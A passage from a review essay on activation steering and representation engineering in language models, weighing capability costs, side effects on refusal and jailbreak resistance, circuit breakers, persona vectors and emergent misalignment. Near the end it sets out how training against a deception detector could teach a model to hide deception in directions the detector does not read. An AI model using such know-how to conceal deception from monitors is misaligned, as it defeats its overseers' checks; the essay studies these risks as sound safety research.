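Another way to limit damage is to cap the size of the change. Models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale each activation to a standard size before every attention and feed-forward step. If a researcher adds a large vector before the rescaling, the rest of the activation shrinks. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 gives a length of about 14.1. When the model scales the result back to 10, the original content shrinks to 71 per cent of its former size.

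Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, avoid this by rotating the activation. They choose a plane with two perpendicular axes, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The first is the refusal direction, which they compute as a difference of means. The second captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. If $p$ is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, steering to an angle $\theta$ gives

$$h' = h - p + \lVert p \rVert\,(\cos\theta\, b_1 + \sin\theta\, b_2)$$

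If $p$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, steering to 90 degrees replaces it with (0, 5). Its length and everything outside the plane stay the same. The change is at most twice the length of $p$, whereas a steering coefficient has no upper limit. The researcher also does not have to retune the strength for each layer, even though activations get much longer towards the end of the network.

Vu and Nguyen also propose an adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards refusal. They tested it on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10-degree intervals around the circle. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. Accuracy on six small benchmarks, including versions of MMLU and GSM8K, stayed close to the unsteered level almost everywhere and sometimes exceeded it. However, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5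 scored lower between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen think this is because other features share the plane of rotation in small models. Without the adaptive check, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, but the larger ones did not.

The results are encouraging but not very precise, because each benchmark had only 100 questions. If steering changed ten answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the score would typically move by about three points with no real change in ability, so a true loss of three points would be easy to miss.

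The adaptive check probably also explains much of the good result. In Vu and Nguyen's data, activations from harmful requests point towards refusal and those from harmless requests point away from it. Exam questions are harmless, so the method presumably left most of their activations unchanged. In that case, the benchmarks measure how well the check recognises unrelated text, not how well the model performs under steering. This may be all a developer needs for refusal, because harmful requests are rare and separate from ordinary work. But a model can be honest or dishonest in any answer, including a difficult one, so steering for honesty may have to be active during the tasks where a loss of capability matters most.

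### Why the results differ

Strength accounts for a good deal of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues point out that FaithSteer-BENCH, another benchmark from 2026, tests each method at a single setting, so the result depends on where that setting falls on the trade-off curve. Because raw coefficients are not comparable across layers or models, Raj reports the length of the push relative to a typical activation at the same layer:

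$$\eta = \frac{\text{length of the push}}{\text{average length of an activation}}$$

A push with $\eta = 0.2$ is a fifth as long as the activation it changes. This ratio closely tracked the rise in perplexity, and it makes experiments on different models at least roughly comparable.

The choice of layer can matter as much. Raj found that steering worked best 35 to 52 per cent of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, and 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen. Yang and colleagues applied their single-layer methods at layer 20 in both Gemma models, because some of the methods had been built for that layer. Layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model but 77 per cent of the way through the smaller one, which may be too late. This could explain some of the poor results for the difference of means on the smaller model, though not those on the larger one. Raj's figures may also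 overstate the loss, because Raj chose the layer without considering capability. A neighbouring layer might have changed the behaviour almost as much and done less harm.

Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. In the experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, steering only the model's reply gave slightly better coherence than steering all tokens, but honesty reached only 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77. Two papers could therefore report different losses for the same vector at the same layer and strength just because researchers steered the prompt in only one of them.

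The measured loss also depends on how outputs are scored. Vu and Nguyen found that steered models often solved a GSM8K problem correctly but gave the answer in the wrong format, which a strict scorer counts as a failure. Perplexity, by contrast, can make the loss look smaller than it is. When Vu and Nguyen steered models into complying with harmful requests, the perplexity of the output fell below normal because an unmodified model assigns a higher probability to compliance than to refusal. The low perplexity was a sign that safety training had stopped working rather than a sign of good text.

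Even with these differences, the claim that there is no evidence of a significant loss is wrong. Raj also cites *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), by Sprejer and colleagues, among papers that document losses in accuracy and output quality. Several research groups have now found evidence of a loss when a developer adds a fixed vector to every token, in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For selective methods, the loss can be small on the tests run so far, but those tests are short. The longest reasoning tasks among them are school mathematics problems, and none resembles a programming job with thousands of steps.

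## Effects on other behaviours that capability tests miss

A steered model can answer exam questions as well as before and still behave worse in other ways. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and a preference for short-term reward. The traits had no explicit connection to refusing dangerous requests, but steering changed how often the models complied with such requests.

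### Unrelated traits and dangerous requests

Li and colleagues used contrastive activation addition at several strengths. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

With plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change was 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. With the jailbreaks, steering some traits changed the rate by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

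Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant. Surprisingly, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them safer, though the latter also made them refuse harmless requests more often. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, so steering against sycophancy may make a model somewhat safer, and steering against opposition to LGBTQ rights may make it somewhat less safe.

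Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between the vectors and the refusal direction. Under one of the jailbreaks, this overlap explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between the nine vectors in five of the six models. But when they removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average effect shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent. They suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may restore the removed part.

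They also report that accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence of preserved capability than it sounds. They tested only three of the traits, and MMLU accuracy fell by up to 8.5 points on Llama 2 and rose by up to 12.3 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Gemma scored 22 per cent on MMLU, below chance, with or without steering, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. All four Qwen models had exactly the same TriviaQA score under every vector, so steering may have had no effect on them during that test.

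### Safe on ordinary requests, unsafe on disguised ones

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) provides better evidence for the same pattern. Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They then tested the models' general ability and whether they still refused harmful requests, both with and without each of 25 jailbreaks.

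The table gives their results for the difference of means, as changes in percentage points. The second column shows how many more of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model answered, and the last two show how often it responded safely to harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on plain requests | Safe on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
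| Llama 3.1, 8B | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | +10 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +32 | +1 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | +18 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

None of the changes in MMLU or GSM8K in this table was statistically significant. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K both with and without steering, mainly because it formatted its answers wrongly, so that result means little. A developer who checked only capability and responses to plain harmful requests would probably have approved most of these interventions.

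Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent this loss of refusals by including harmful requests paired with refusals in the vectors' training examples. In Qwen's activations, they found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken one. A fifth method, which removes the part of the vector that overlaps with genuine refusal, often reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

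Goyal and Daumé found the same problem outside refusals, when they steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory. The models still answered well without a document, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more easily.

### What steering each of 67 behaviours does to the others

These experiments looked for particular side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked much more broadly, measuring how steering each of 67 behaviours affected all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours ranged from concise answers and empathy to secure coding and refusal.

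For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector and found the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They then generated four answers at each of five strengths for 96 prompts, which covered tasks such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry $M_{ij}$ in the resulting matrix of side effects is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score against the strength of vector $i$, averaged over the prompts.

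Side effects were common, but most were modest. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour, and each of these also had a statistically significant effect on 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions in a small control experiment.

Many of these effects are also fairly harmless. A single pattern, in which answers become longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in each matrix. A developer might not mind if a more helpful model gives more examples. But on the two Gemma models, this pattern explains less than half of the effects on safety behaviours, so controlling the length and style of answers would not remove those effects.

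The effects are also asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18 to 26 per cent have effects with opposite signs like this. A developer can't infer vector A's effect on behaviour B from vector B's effect on behaviour A, and a symmetric measure such as the similarity of the two vectors can't capture the difference.

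### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues propose a way to predict the matrix from unsteered text alone. They collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, score them on every behaviour, and record activations at the layer where they would steer and at a layer four or five later. From these data they fit two things. A matrix $W$ predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and a probe $r_j$, a linear readout, predicts the score for behaviour $j$ from the later activation. The forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

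$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The method estimates what the push will look like a few layers later and checks whether it points towards or away from behaviour $j$.

The forecast uses different vectors for causing a behaviour and recognising it, so the predicted effect of steering A on B can differ from that of steering B on A. In an invented two-dimensional example where $W$ changes nothing, let the steering vectors be $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$, and the recognition vectors be $r_A = (1, -0.5)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Each steering vector raises its own behaviour by 1, but $v_A$ also raises B by 0.5, while $v_B$ lowers A by 0.5.

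Ong and colleagues tested the method on vectors whose effects it had not been given, using only the 37 to 46 behaviours that their probes could detect reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, when the highest possible given measurement noise was 0.83 to 0.91. Among the 10 per cent of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

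The method does better than chance but is far from an adequate safety check. The tenth of effects it flagged included only 18 to 23 per cent of those that were actually among the largest tenth. On comparable cases, it was not clearly better at predicting the direction of an effect than the simple similarity of two steering vectors, although it also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement reached their preset standard on only four.

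### Which safety behaviours move together

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrate on behaviours that matter for safety. They tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 18 datasets. The targets were less hallucination, less social bias, and the removal of refusal, which is what an attacker would want. They summarise the side effects of each intervention as

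$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on test $d$ before and after steering, and the $n$ tests exclude the target behaviour. If nine tests don't change and a tenth moves by 30 points, $E$ is 9.5. Squaring the changes means that improvements count as much as losses, so $E$ measures how much else steering changed, not how much harm it did.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, and moral and political judgements changed the most. Their average $E$ was above 10 points on Llama 3.1 and about 5 on the other two models. For reasoning, it was below 2 points on all three. However, Siu and colleagues allowed only 64 tokens per answer and required immediate responses, so their tests would probably miss the losses that Raj found on arithmetic problems solved in written steps.

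Removing refusal often made models more sycophantic. It also made Llama much worse on tests of explicit bias and everyday morality, but had almost no effect on Qwen's scores. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The paper gives the largest political shifts from this steering as 28 points left and 25 right, while the conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives 19 and 21. Reducing one kind of bias sometimes increased another. These effects differ so much between models that a developer cannot safely assume a vector that was harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

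No method was best for every target. For removing refusal, two methods that project out a difference of means had the best ratio of intended effect to side effects. For hallucination on Llama, adding a direction found by PCA had the best ratio and also improved some social behaviours.

### Steering only when a condition is met

By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but side effects often more than doubled.

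They also tried conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The researcher computes a condition vector $c$ from examples of prompts that should trigger steering, and then compares each new prompt's activation $h(x)$ with it. For an added vector, the rule is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h(x), c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. This approach makes one decision for the whole prompt, unlike the selective methods that check every token.

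In tests by Siu and colleagues, conditional steering removed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. It also usually reduced hallucination the most, with only slightly more side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions so closely that steering switched on when it should have stayed off. Even with the condition, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements.

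A condition also has to detect prompts that someone has deliberately disguised. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak can make a harmful request look harmless in activation space, so the condition could presumably fail to detect such a request.

### Whether these effects belong in the safety tax

Some side effects are clearly part of the safety tax. Customers will dislike a model that refuses harmless requests or flatters them, so a developer may decide against the intervention even if the model's scores on capability tests are unchanged.

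Greater compliance with dangerous requests may not make the model less useful to ordinary customers, so it makes more sense to subtract it from the method's safety benefit than to add it to the tax. It also complicates the case for defence in depth. In Goyal and Daumé's test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama responded unsafely to 45 per cent of disguised requests before steering and 73 per cent after it. If a separate filter missed one in ten of these answers whether or not the model was steered, harmful answers would get through for 4.5 per cent of requests without steering and 7.3 per cent with it. Dung and Mai's table shows which conditions defeat each technique, but not whether one technique weakens another.

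This example overstates the problem for safety-minded developers, since Goyal and Daumé were trying to make the model less cautious. Steering for honesty need not weaken refusals, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that steering against sycophancy may strengthen them. The hallucination results on Llama are more worrying because these developers do want to reduce hallucination.

Ordinary fine-tuning has side effects too. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened the effects of safety training, and others in which RLHF increased sycophancy and political bias. They did not run their own tests on fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether steering or fine-tuning does more harm. Yang and colleagues did compare the two, but their score combines changes in safety with losses of capability.

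Defenders of steering can reply that developers can find these effects before deployment. Ong and colleagues argue that forecasting can do this, although measuring the effects directly looks more useful for a single intervention. Testing one vector with their method takes 1,920 answers, about as many as they need to fit the forecasting model, and roughly three GPU-hours, judging by their running times. Forecasting is worthwhile when a developer wants to screen dozens of vectors. A developer could also extend Raj's capability budget to other behaviours and reject any steering strength that might make the model more than, say, two points less safe.

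Such a limit covers only the behaviours and prompts that the developer tests. Ong and colleagues' prompts include borderline-harmful requests but do not test resistance to jailbreaks, where both Li and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé found the largest changes. Adding known jailbreaks to the tests would help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that vectors tuned against known attacks may not resist new ones.

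## Training the change into the weights

A developer can also train a model to produce the shifted activations itself, so that nothing has to be added while the model runs. This might do less damage than adding a fixed shift, because training can specify which activations should stay the same as well as which should change.

### Low-Rank Representation Adaptation

In 2023, Zou and colleagues got their best results on TruthfulQA with contrast vectors, which require two extra passes through the model for every question. To avoid those passes, they introduced Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), which trains low-rank adapters to have much the same effect as the contrast vectors.

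Each training example starts as a question and answer from a general instruction dataset. The developer writes it in three versions: a plain one ($x$), one with an instruction to answer truthfully ($x^{+}$), and one with an instruction to answer untruthfully ($x^{-}$). The original model, which stays frozen, processes all three. At each target layer $l$, the difference between its activations on the two instructed versions is the contrast vector $c_l(x)$. The model with adapters then processes only the plain version, and training adjusts the adapters to reduce the loss

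$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \left\lVert m \left( \tilde{h}_l(x) - \left[ h_l(x) + \alpha\, c_l(x) + \beta\, v_l \right] \right) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\tilde{h}_l(x)$ is the activation of the model with adapters, and the square brackets contain its target, which is the frozen model's activation on the same plain text, $h_l(x)$, plus $\alpha$ times the contrast vector. The term $\beta v_l$ lets the developer add a fixed reading vector too, but Zou and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero when training for honesty. The mask $m$ is 0 for tokens before the response and 1 from the response onwards, so the loss ignores activations on the question. The double bars denote the distance between the activations and their targets. Many losses square this distance, which weakens the pull towards the target as the activation gets closer, but this loss leaves it unsquared, so the pull stays equally strong.

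Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the plain text gave (2, 1), the truthful version (4, 2) and the untruthful version (1, 2). The contrast vector is (3, 0), and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is (3.5, 1). The adapters have no effect at first, so the loss starts at 1.5. Once training has moved the activation to (3, 1), the loss is 0.5. The model now behaves somewhat as if it had been asked to be truthful, although the prompt doesn't mention truth.

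For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Zou and colleagues attached adapters to two attention matrices in each of five layers, which added about 655,000 trained parameters, or 0.01 per cent of the model's size. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. A developer can then merge the adapters into the original weights, so the model generates text as fast as before. They set $\alpha$ to 5, compared with 0.25 for contrast vectors at run time, but the activations presumably remain well short of their targets after such short training.

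LoRRA raised the smaller model's TruthfulQA score from 31.0 to 42.3 per cent, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 35.9 to 47.5. These gains are about two thirds of those from contrast vectors. The larger model's accuracy on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions also rose during training. That is encouraging, but the training was meant to teach something close to choosing the true answer, and Zou and colleagues used validation questions from one of the three sets to decide when to stop.

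They also trained both models against immorality and power-seeking and had them play 30 text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures players' conduct as well as their success. The scores for immorality and power fell by only 4 to 7 per cent. Game reward hardly changed on the smaller model (19.5 to 19.4) and rose on the larger one (17.7 to 18.8).

Representation tuning is a simpler approach that uses one fixed direction instead of a new target for each example. The loss rewards alignment between the activations and the direction to train a concept in, and penalises it to train the concept out. Training a concept out this way is a permanent counterpart of projection. Training too hard towards a direction presumably has the same effect as steering too strongly.

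### Circuit breakers

LoRRA's loss specifies only what should change. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) added a second term for what should stay the same. They wanted to stop a model from completing harmful answers even after a jailbreak has got past its refusals.

The developer collects two sets of text. The first contains harmful answers, and the second contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, examples of refusals. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, the two losses are

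$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h(x_s), \tilde{h}(x_s)\right)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \left\lVert h(x_r) - \tilde{h}(x_r) \right\rVert_2$$

where $h$ again comes from the frozen model and $\tilde{h}$ from the one in training. The first loss falls as the new activations on harmful text turn away from the original ones, and reaches zero when they are perpendicular. The maximum stops training from pushing them further, into the opposite direction. The second loss keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

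At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

At the start, all the weight is on disrupting the harmful activations. By the end, the two aims count equally.

Zou and colleagues tested the result on two chat models. They measured capability with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and with the average of six standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. "Harmful answers" is the average rate at which the models complied with harmful requests, with and without various attacks. "Needless refusals" is the share of ordinary user requests that the models refused.

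| Model | MT-Bench | Six benchmarks | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.60 | 65.4% | 76.7% | 2.0% |
| With circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.05 | 68.8% | 38.1% | 2.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3% | 3.8% | 6.2% |

The behaviour changed greatly, but capability barely fell. R2D2, an existing Mistral model trained on examples of attacks, did worse on every measure in the first three columns, with 6.00 on MT-Bench and 31.7 per cent harmful answers. R2D2 also had a different training history, so the choice of defence may not account for the whole gap. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later found that the robustness claims may have been too strong.

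The last column shows that needless refusals nearly tripled on Llama, which would mean about 40,000 more refusals in every million ordinary requests. Customers would notice this, but neither capability score measures it. The low capability loss also depended on which ordinary text went into the second set. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of that set, the Llama model resisted attacks better but lost capability.

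They also tested a method that leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier read the model's activations at each token and replaced the answer with a refusal if it detected harm. They set its threshold so that it caused as many needless refusals as retraining with circuit breakers did. Across five kinds of test, Llama's average rate of harmful answers fell from 32.6 per cent to 6.8 per cent with the classifier and 3.1 per cent with circuit breakers. Mistral's fell from 80.6 per cent to 14.3 per cent with the classifier and 11.2 per cent with circuit breakers. The classifier had an easier test, because the attacks were not designed to evade it. Still, reading the activations gives most of the benefit of retraining and cannot damage the answers that the classifier lets through.

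### Keeping a trait out during other training

Developers often find that a model fine-tuned to learn something useful has also picked up a bad trait from the same data. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to guard against it, because other researchers have traced it to internal features that represent bad "personas". Two methods from 2025 try to do this during fine-tuning.

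The first uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the persona vector is the difference between its mean activations in the two cases. A developer can subtract this vector at run time. In preventive steering, the developer instead adds it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

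Adding the bad trait during training can leave the model with less of it afterwards, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the training data are easiest to reproduce when activations score 4 along the trait's direction. Without steering, the weights learn to produce that 4. If the vector supplies 3, the weights need to learn only 1, which remains when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 5, the weights learn −1. This reconciles two common explanations, that the vector removes the need for the model to move towards the trait and that, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) puts it, the weights have to move away to compensate.

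Steering away from a trait during training should make it worse, because the weights have to learn more of the trait to offset the push. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed this in a full fine-tuning run. When they steered away from the persona direction, the rate of broad misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent, whereas a random push of the same size lowered it. A developer who steers away from a trait during training, as they would at run time, may therefore strengthen it.

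The second method, concept ablation fine-tuning, comes from Casademunt and colleagues. It removes the trait from the activations throughout training. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concept, each activation becomes

$$h' = h - U U^{\top} h$$

The trait's score is then zero whatever the weights are. The same projection applies when weight updates are calculated, so no update can come from moving along those directions. The model has to fit the data in some other way, ideally by learning only the narrow task.

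Drake and Eberstadt tested a closely related method that removes a single persona direction. In a low-rank fine-tuning run, broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when they removed a random direction, and the model still learned the coding task. In full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. The direction clearly contributes to misalignment, but close to half of the misalignment in the larger model remained after its removal.

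These rates need some caution because emergent misalignment is an unreliable test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that it is highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Models seemed to recover quickly after a little good training, but this effect mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add that the usual tests can count a loss of capability as misalignment. A method could therefore appear to keep a model aligned when it only kept it capable.

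### Steering during training and afterwards

Chen and Arditi recommended preventive steering in 2025 because it preserves MMLU accuracy. This is plausible because the vector is absent at deployment, so it cannot disturb the model's activations on an MMLU question. Any loss of accuracy must come from what the model learned in fine-tuning.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured the performance cost on two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the vector for that trait at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, and the answers stayed coherent. This supports the claim that the performance cost is low, although MMLU would not reveal a loss on longer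 problems.

The vectors only partly kept the traits out. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent. With the vectors at their highest strength, sycophancy was still 28 per cent on Llama and 60 and 76 per cent on the Qwen models, and hallucination was higher than sycophancy on two of the three models. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, than on hallucination. The table shows the HarmBench results.

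| Model | Hallucination at strength 3 | Harmful answers at strength 0 | Harmful answers at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

A vector for hallucination did more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector largely counteracted this. But with the sycophancy vector, the larger Qwen model complied with 59 per cent of the unsafe requests in another test, up from 42 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

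Subtracting the vector at run time reduced trait scores to below 6 per cent on every model. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent, except in the hallucination test on Llama, where it fell to 40 per cent at the highest strength. Comparing these results with those for preventive steering is unfair, although run-time steering looks much more effective, because Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, whose trait scores were only 4 to 34 per cent before steering. They also did not measure MMLU under run-time steering. Their results therefore can't show which method loses less capability for the same improvement in behaviour.

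### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested whether the model still learns what the developer wants to teach it, which MMLU does not measure. This matters because a method that prevented all learning would also prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers built nine sets of training data that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the model learned to answer in French from examples that also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. They measured both traits on other prompts, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families.

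They compared ordinary fine-tuning with preventive steering, concept ablation and two methods that do not use directions. One of these, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad trait to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. The other penalises the model if its answers to neutral questions drift from the answers it gave before fine-tuning.

Riché and colleagues also proposed the inoculation adapter. They first train a low-rank adapter on the bad trait alone and freeze it. They then attach it while a second adapter learns the real task, and discard the first adapter afterward. The method follows the same logic as preventive steering, but the first adapter can express the trait in a more complicated way than a single vector can.

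Among the existing methods, preventive steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs on average between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. Concept ablation did worse, and the penalty on drift did worst. One version of the new method, which learns when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventive steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly. Another version suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as preventive steering but kept as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning.

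Preventive steering therefore loses some of the wanted trait compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This reduces performance, because developers fine-tune models to gain abilities, and a model can learn less of its new task while its MMLU score stays the same. The size of the loss is unclear because the results varied greatly between the nine datasets and the confidence intervals for the averages are wide. Riché and colleagues also tested only one steering strength, and another might have done better.

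### Whether training lowers the performance cost

Training the change into the weights seems to help most when the developer can specify which activations should stay the same. Circuit breakers do this with their second loss, and selective steering does something similar with a threshold. Both lose little capability on standard tests. Preventive steering achieves a similar result by removing the vector before deployment. LoRRA has neither protection, and the evidence that it loses little capability comes from small changes in behaviour or from tests close to the target.

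Training the change into the weights still harms performance when the target behaviour is mixed up with ordinary work. Circuit breakers made Llama refuse ordinary requests more often, even though harmful requests are rare and fairly distinct. Ordinary work would be harder to protect when changing honesty, because a developer could hardly collect ordinary text on which honesty-related activations should stay fixed. Once merged, the change also applies to every input, so a developer who finds that it harms legal work, for example, can't switch it off for lawyers without keeping a second version of the model.

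None of these experiments compares capability under run-time steering with capability under a trained-in change that alters behaviour by the same amount. Nor do they show that training on activations generally harms performance less than well-designed training on text. Circuit breakers and preventive steering do reduce scores on standard benchmarks only slightly, but the experiments show this only for those designs, not for everything that Dung and Mai's phrase covers.

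### Whether training teaches concealment

Dung and Mai's concern about dangerous generalisation was that training may teach a system to deceive better instead of making it stop.

A small example shows how training could hide deception from a detector without removing it. Suppose a model deceives whenever the two numbers in its activation add up to 3 or more, and the developer's detector reads only the first number. A deceptive activation of (3, 0) gives a reading of 3, and the developer trains the model until the reading is zero. Training could move the activation to (0, 0), which ends the deception, or to (0, 3), where the model still deceives but the detector misses it. The loss is the same in both cases. In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, forcing the score along one direction to zero still lets the activation vary in the 4,095 others.

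The best reply is that a model learns concealment only if training both penalises the signal and rewards the behaviour. In the example, (0, 0) is closer to the starting point than (0, 3), so training may well move the model to (0, 0) if nothing rewards deception. Circuit breakers fit this reply fairly well, because they train on fixed examples of harmful text and nothing in the loss rewards the model for producing such text in another way. Preventive steering never penalises the signal at all.

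How reassuring this is depends on the rest of the model's training. If human raters reward answers that merely look right, the model can earn reward by deceiving them, and a penalty on the detector's reading then favours deception that the detector misses. The same could happen if a developer trains the change in and later resumes reinforcement learning with the penalty still in place. If the model already had reasons to deceive, the risk would exist even without rewards for deception. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training, but detectors that read nearly the same direction would probably miss the same deception.

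The evidence on concealment is mostly indirect, but it shows that unwanted behaviour can persist in conditions that standard tests don't cover. Riché and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, models can still be misaligned when given particular prompts. In Riché and colleagues' own tests, models that had undergone inoculation prompting became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if it told the model *not* to be malicious. These models had learned to show the trait only under certain conditions, which would mislead a developer in much the same way as if they had learned to evade a detector.

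Inoculation adapters left far fewer of these triggers, perhaps because no prompt during training marks when the trait should appear. Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor search for harmful behaviour over 20 ten-turn conversations per model. For two versions of the adapter, the auditor found no prompts that made the trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone or greatly reduced, since a search can miss triggers it doesn't try.

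## Whether it finds what drives a behaviour

Steering a model at run time and training a change into its weights both depend on the researcher having found the right thing to change. Dung and Mai take it for granted that representation engineering finds it, which is more than the researchers who named the method claim. They write that it "detects the relevant circuits of the neural network that drive a behavior", and infer that it will probably work on systems of any capability.

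### Circuits and representations

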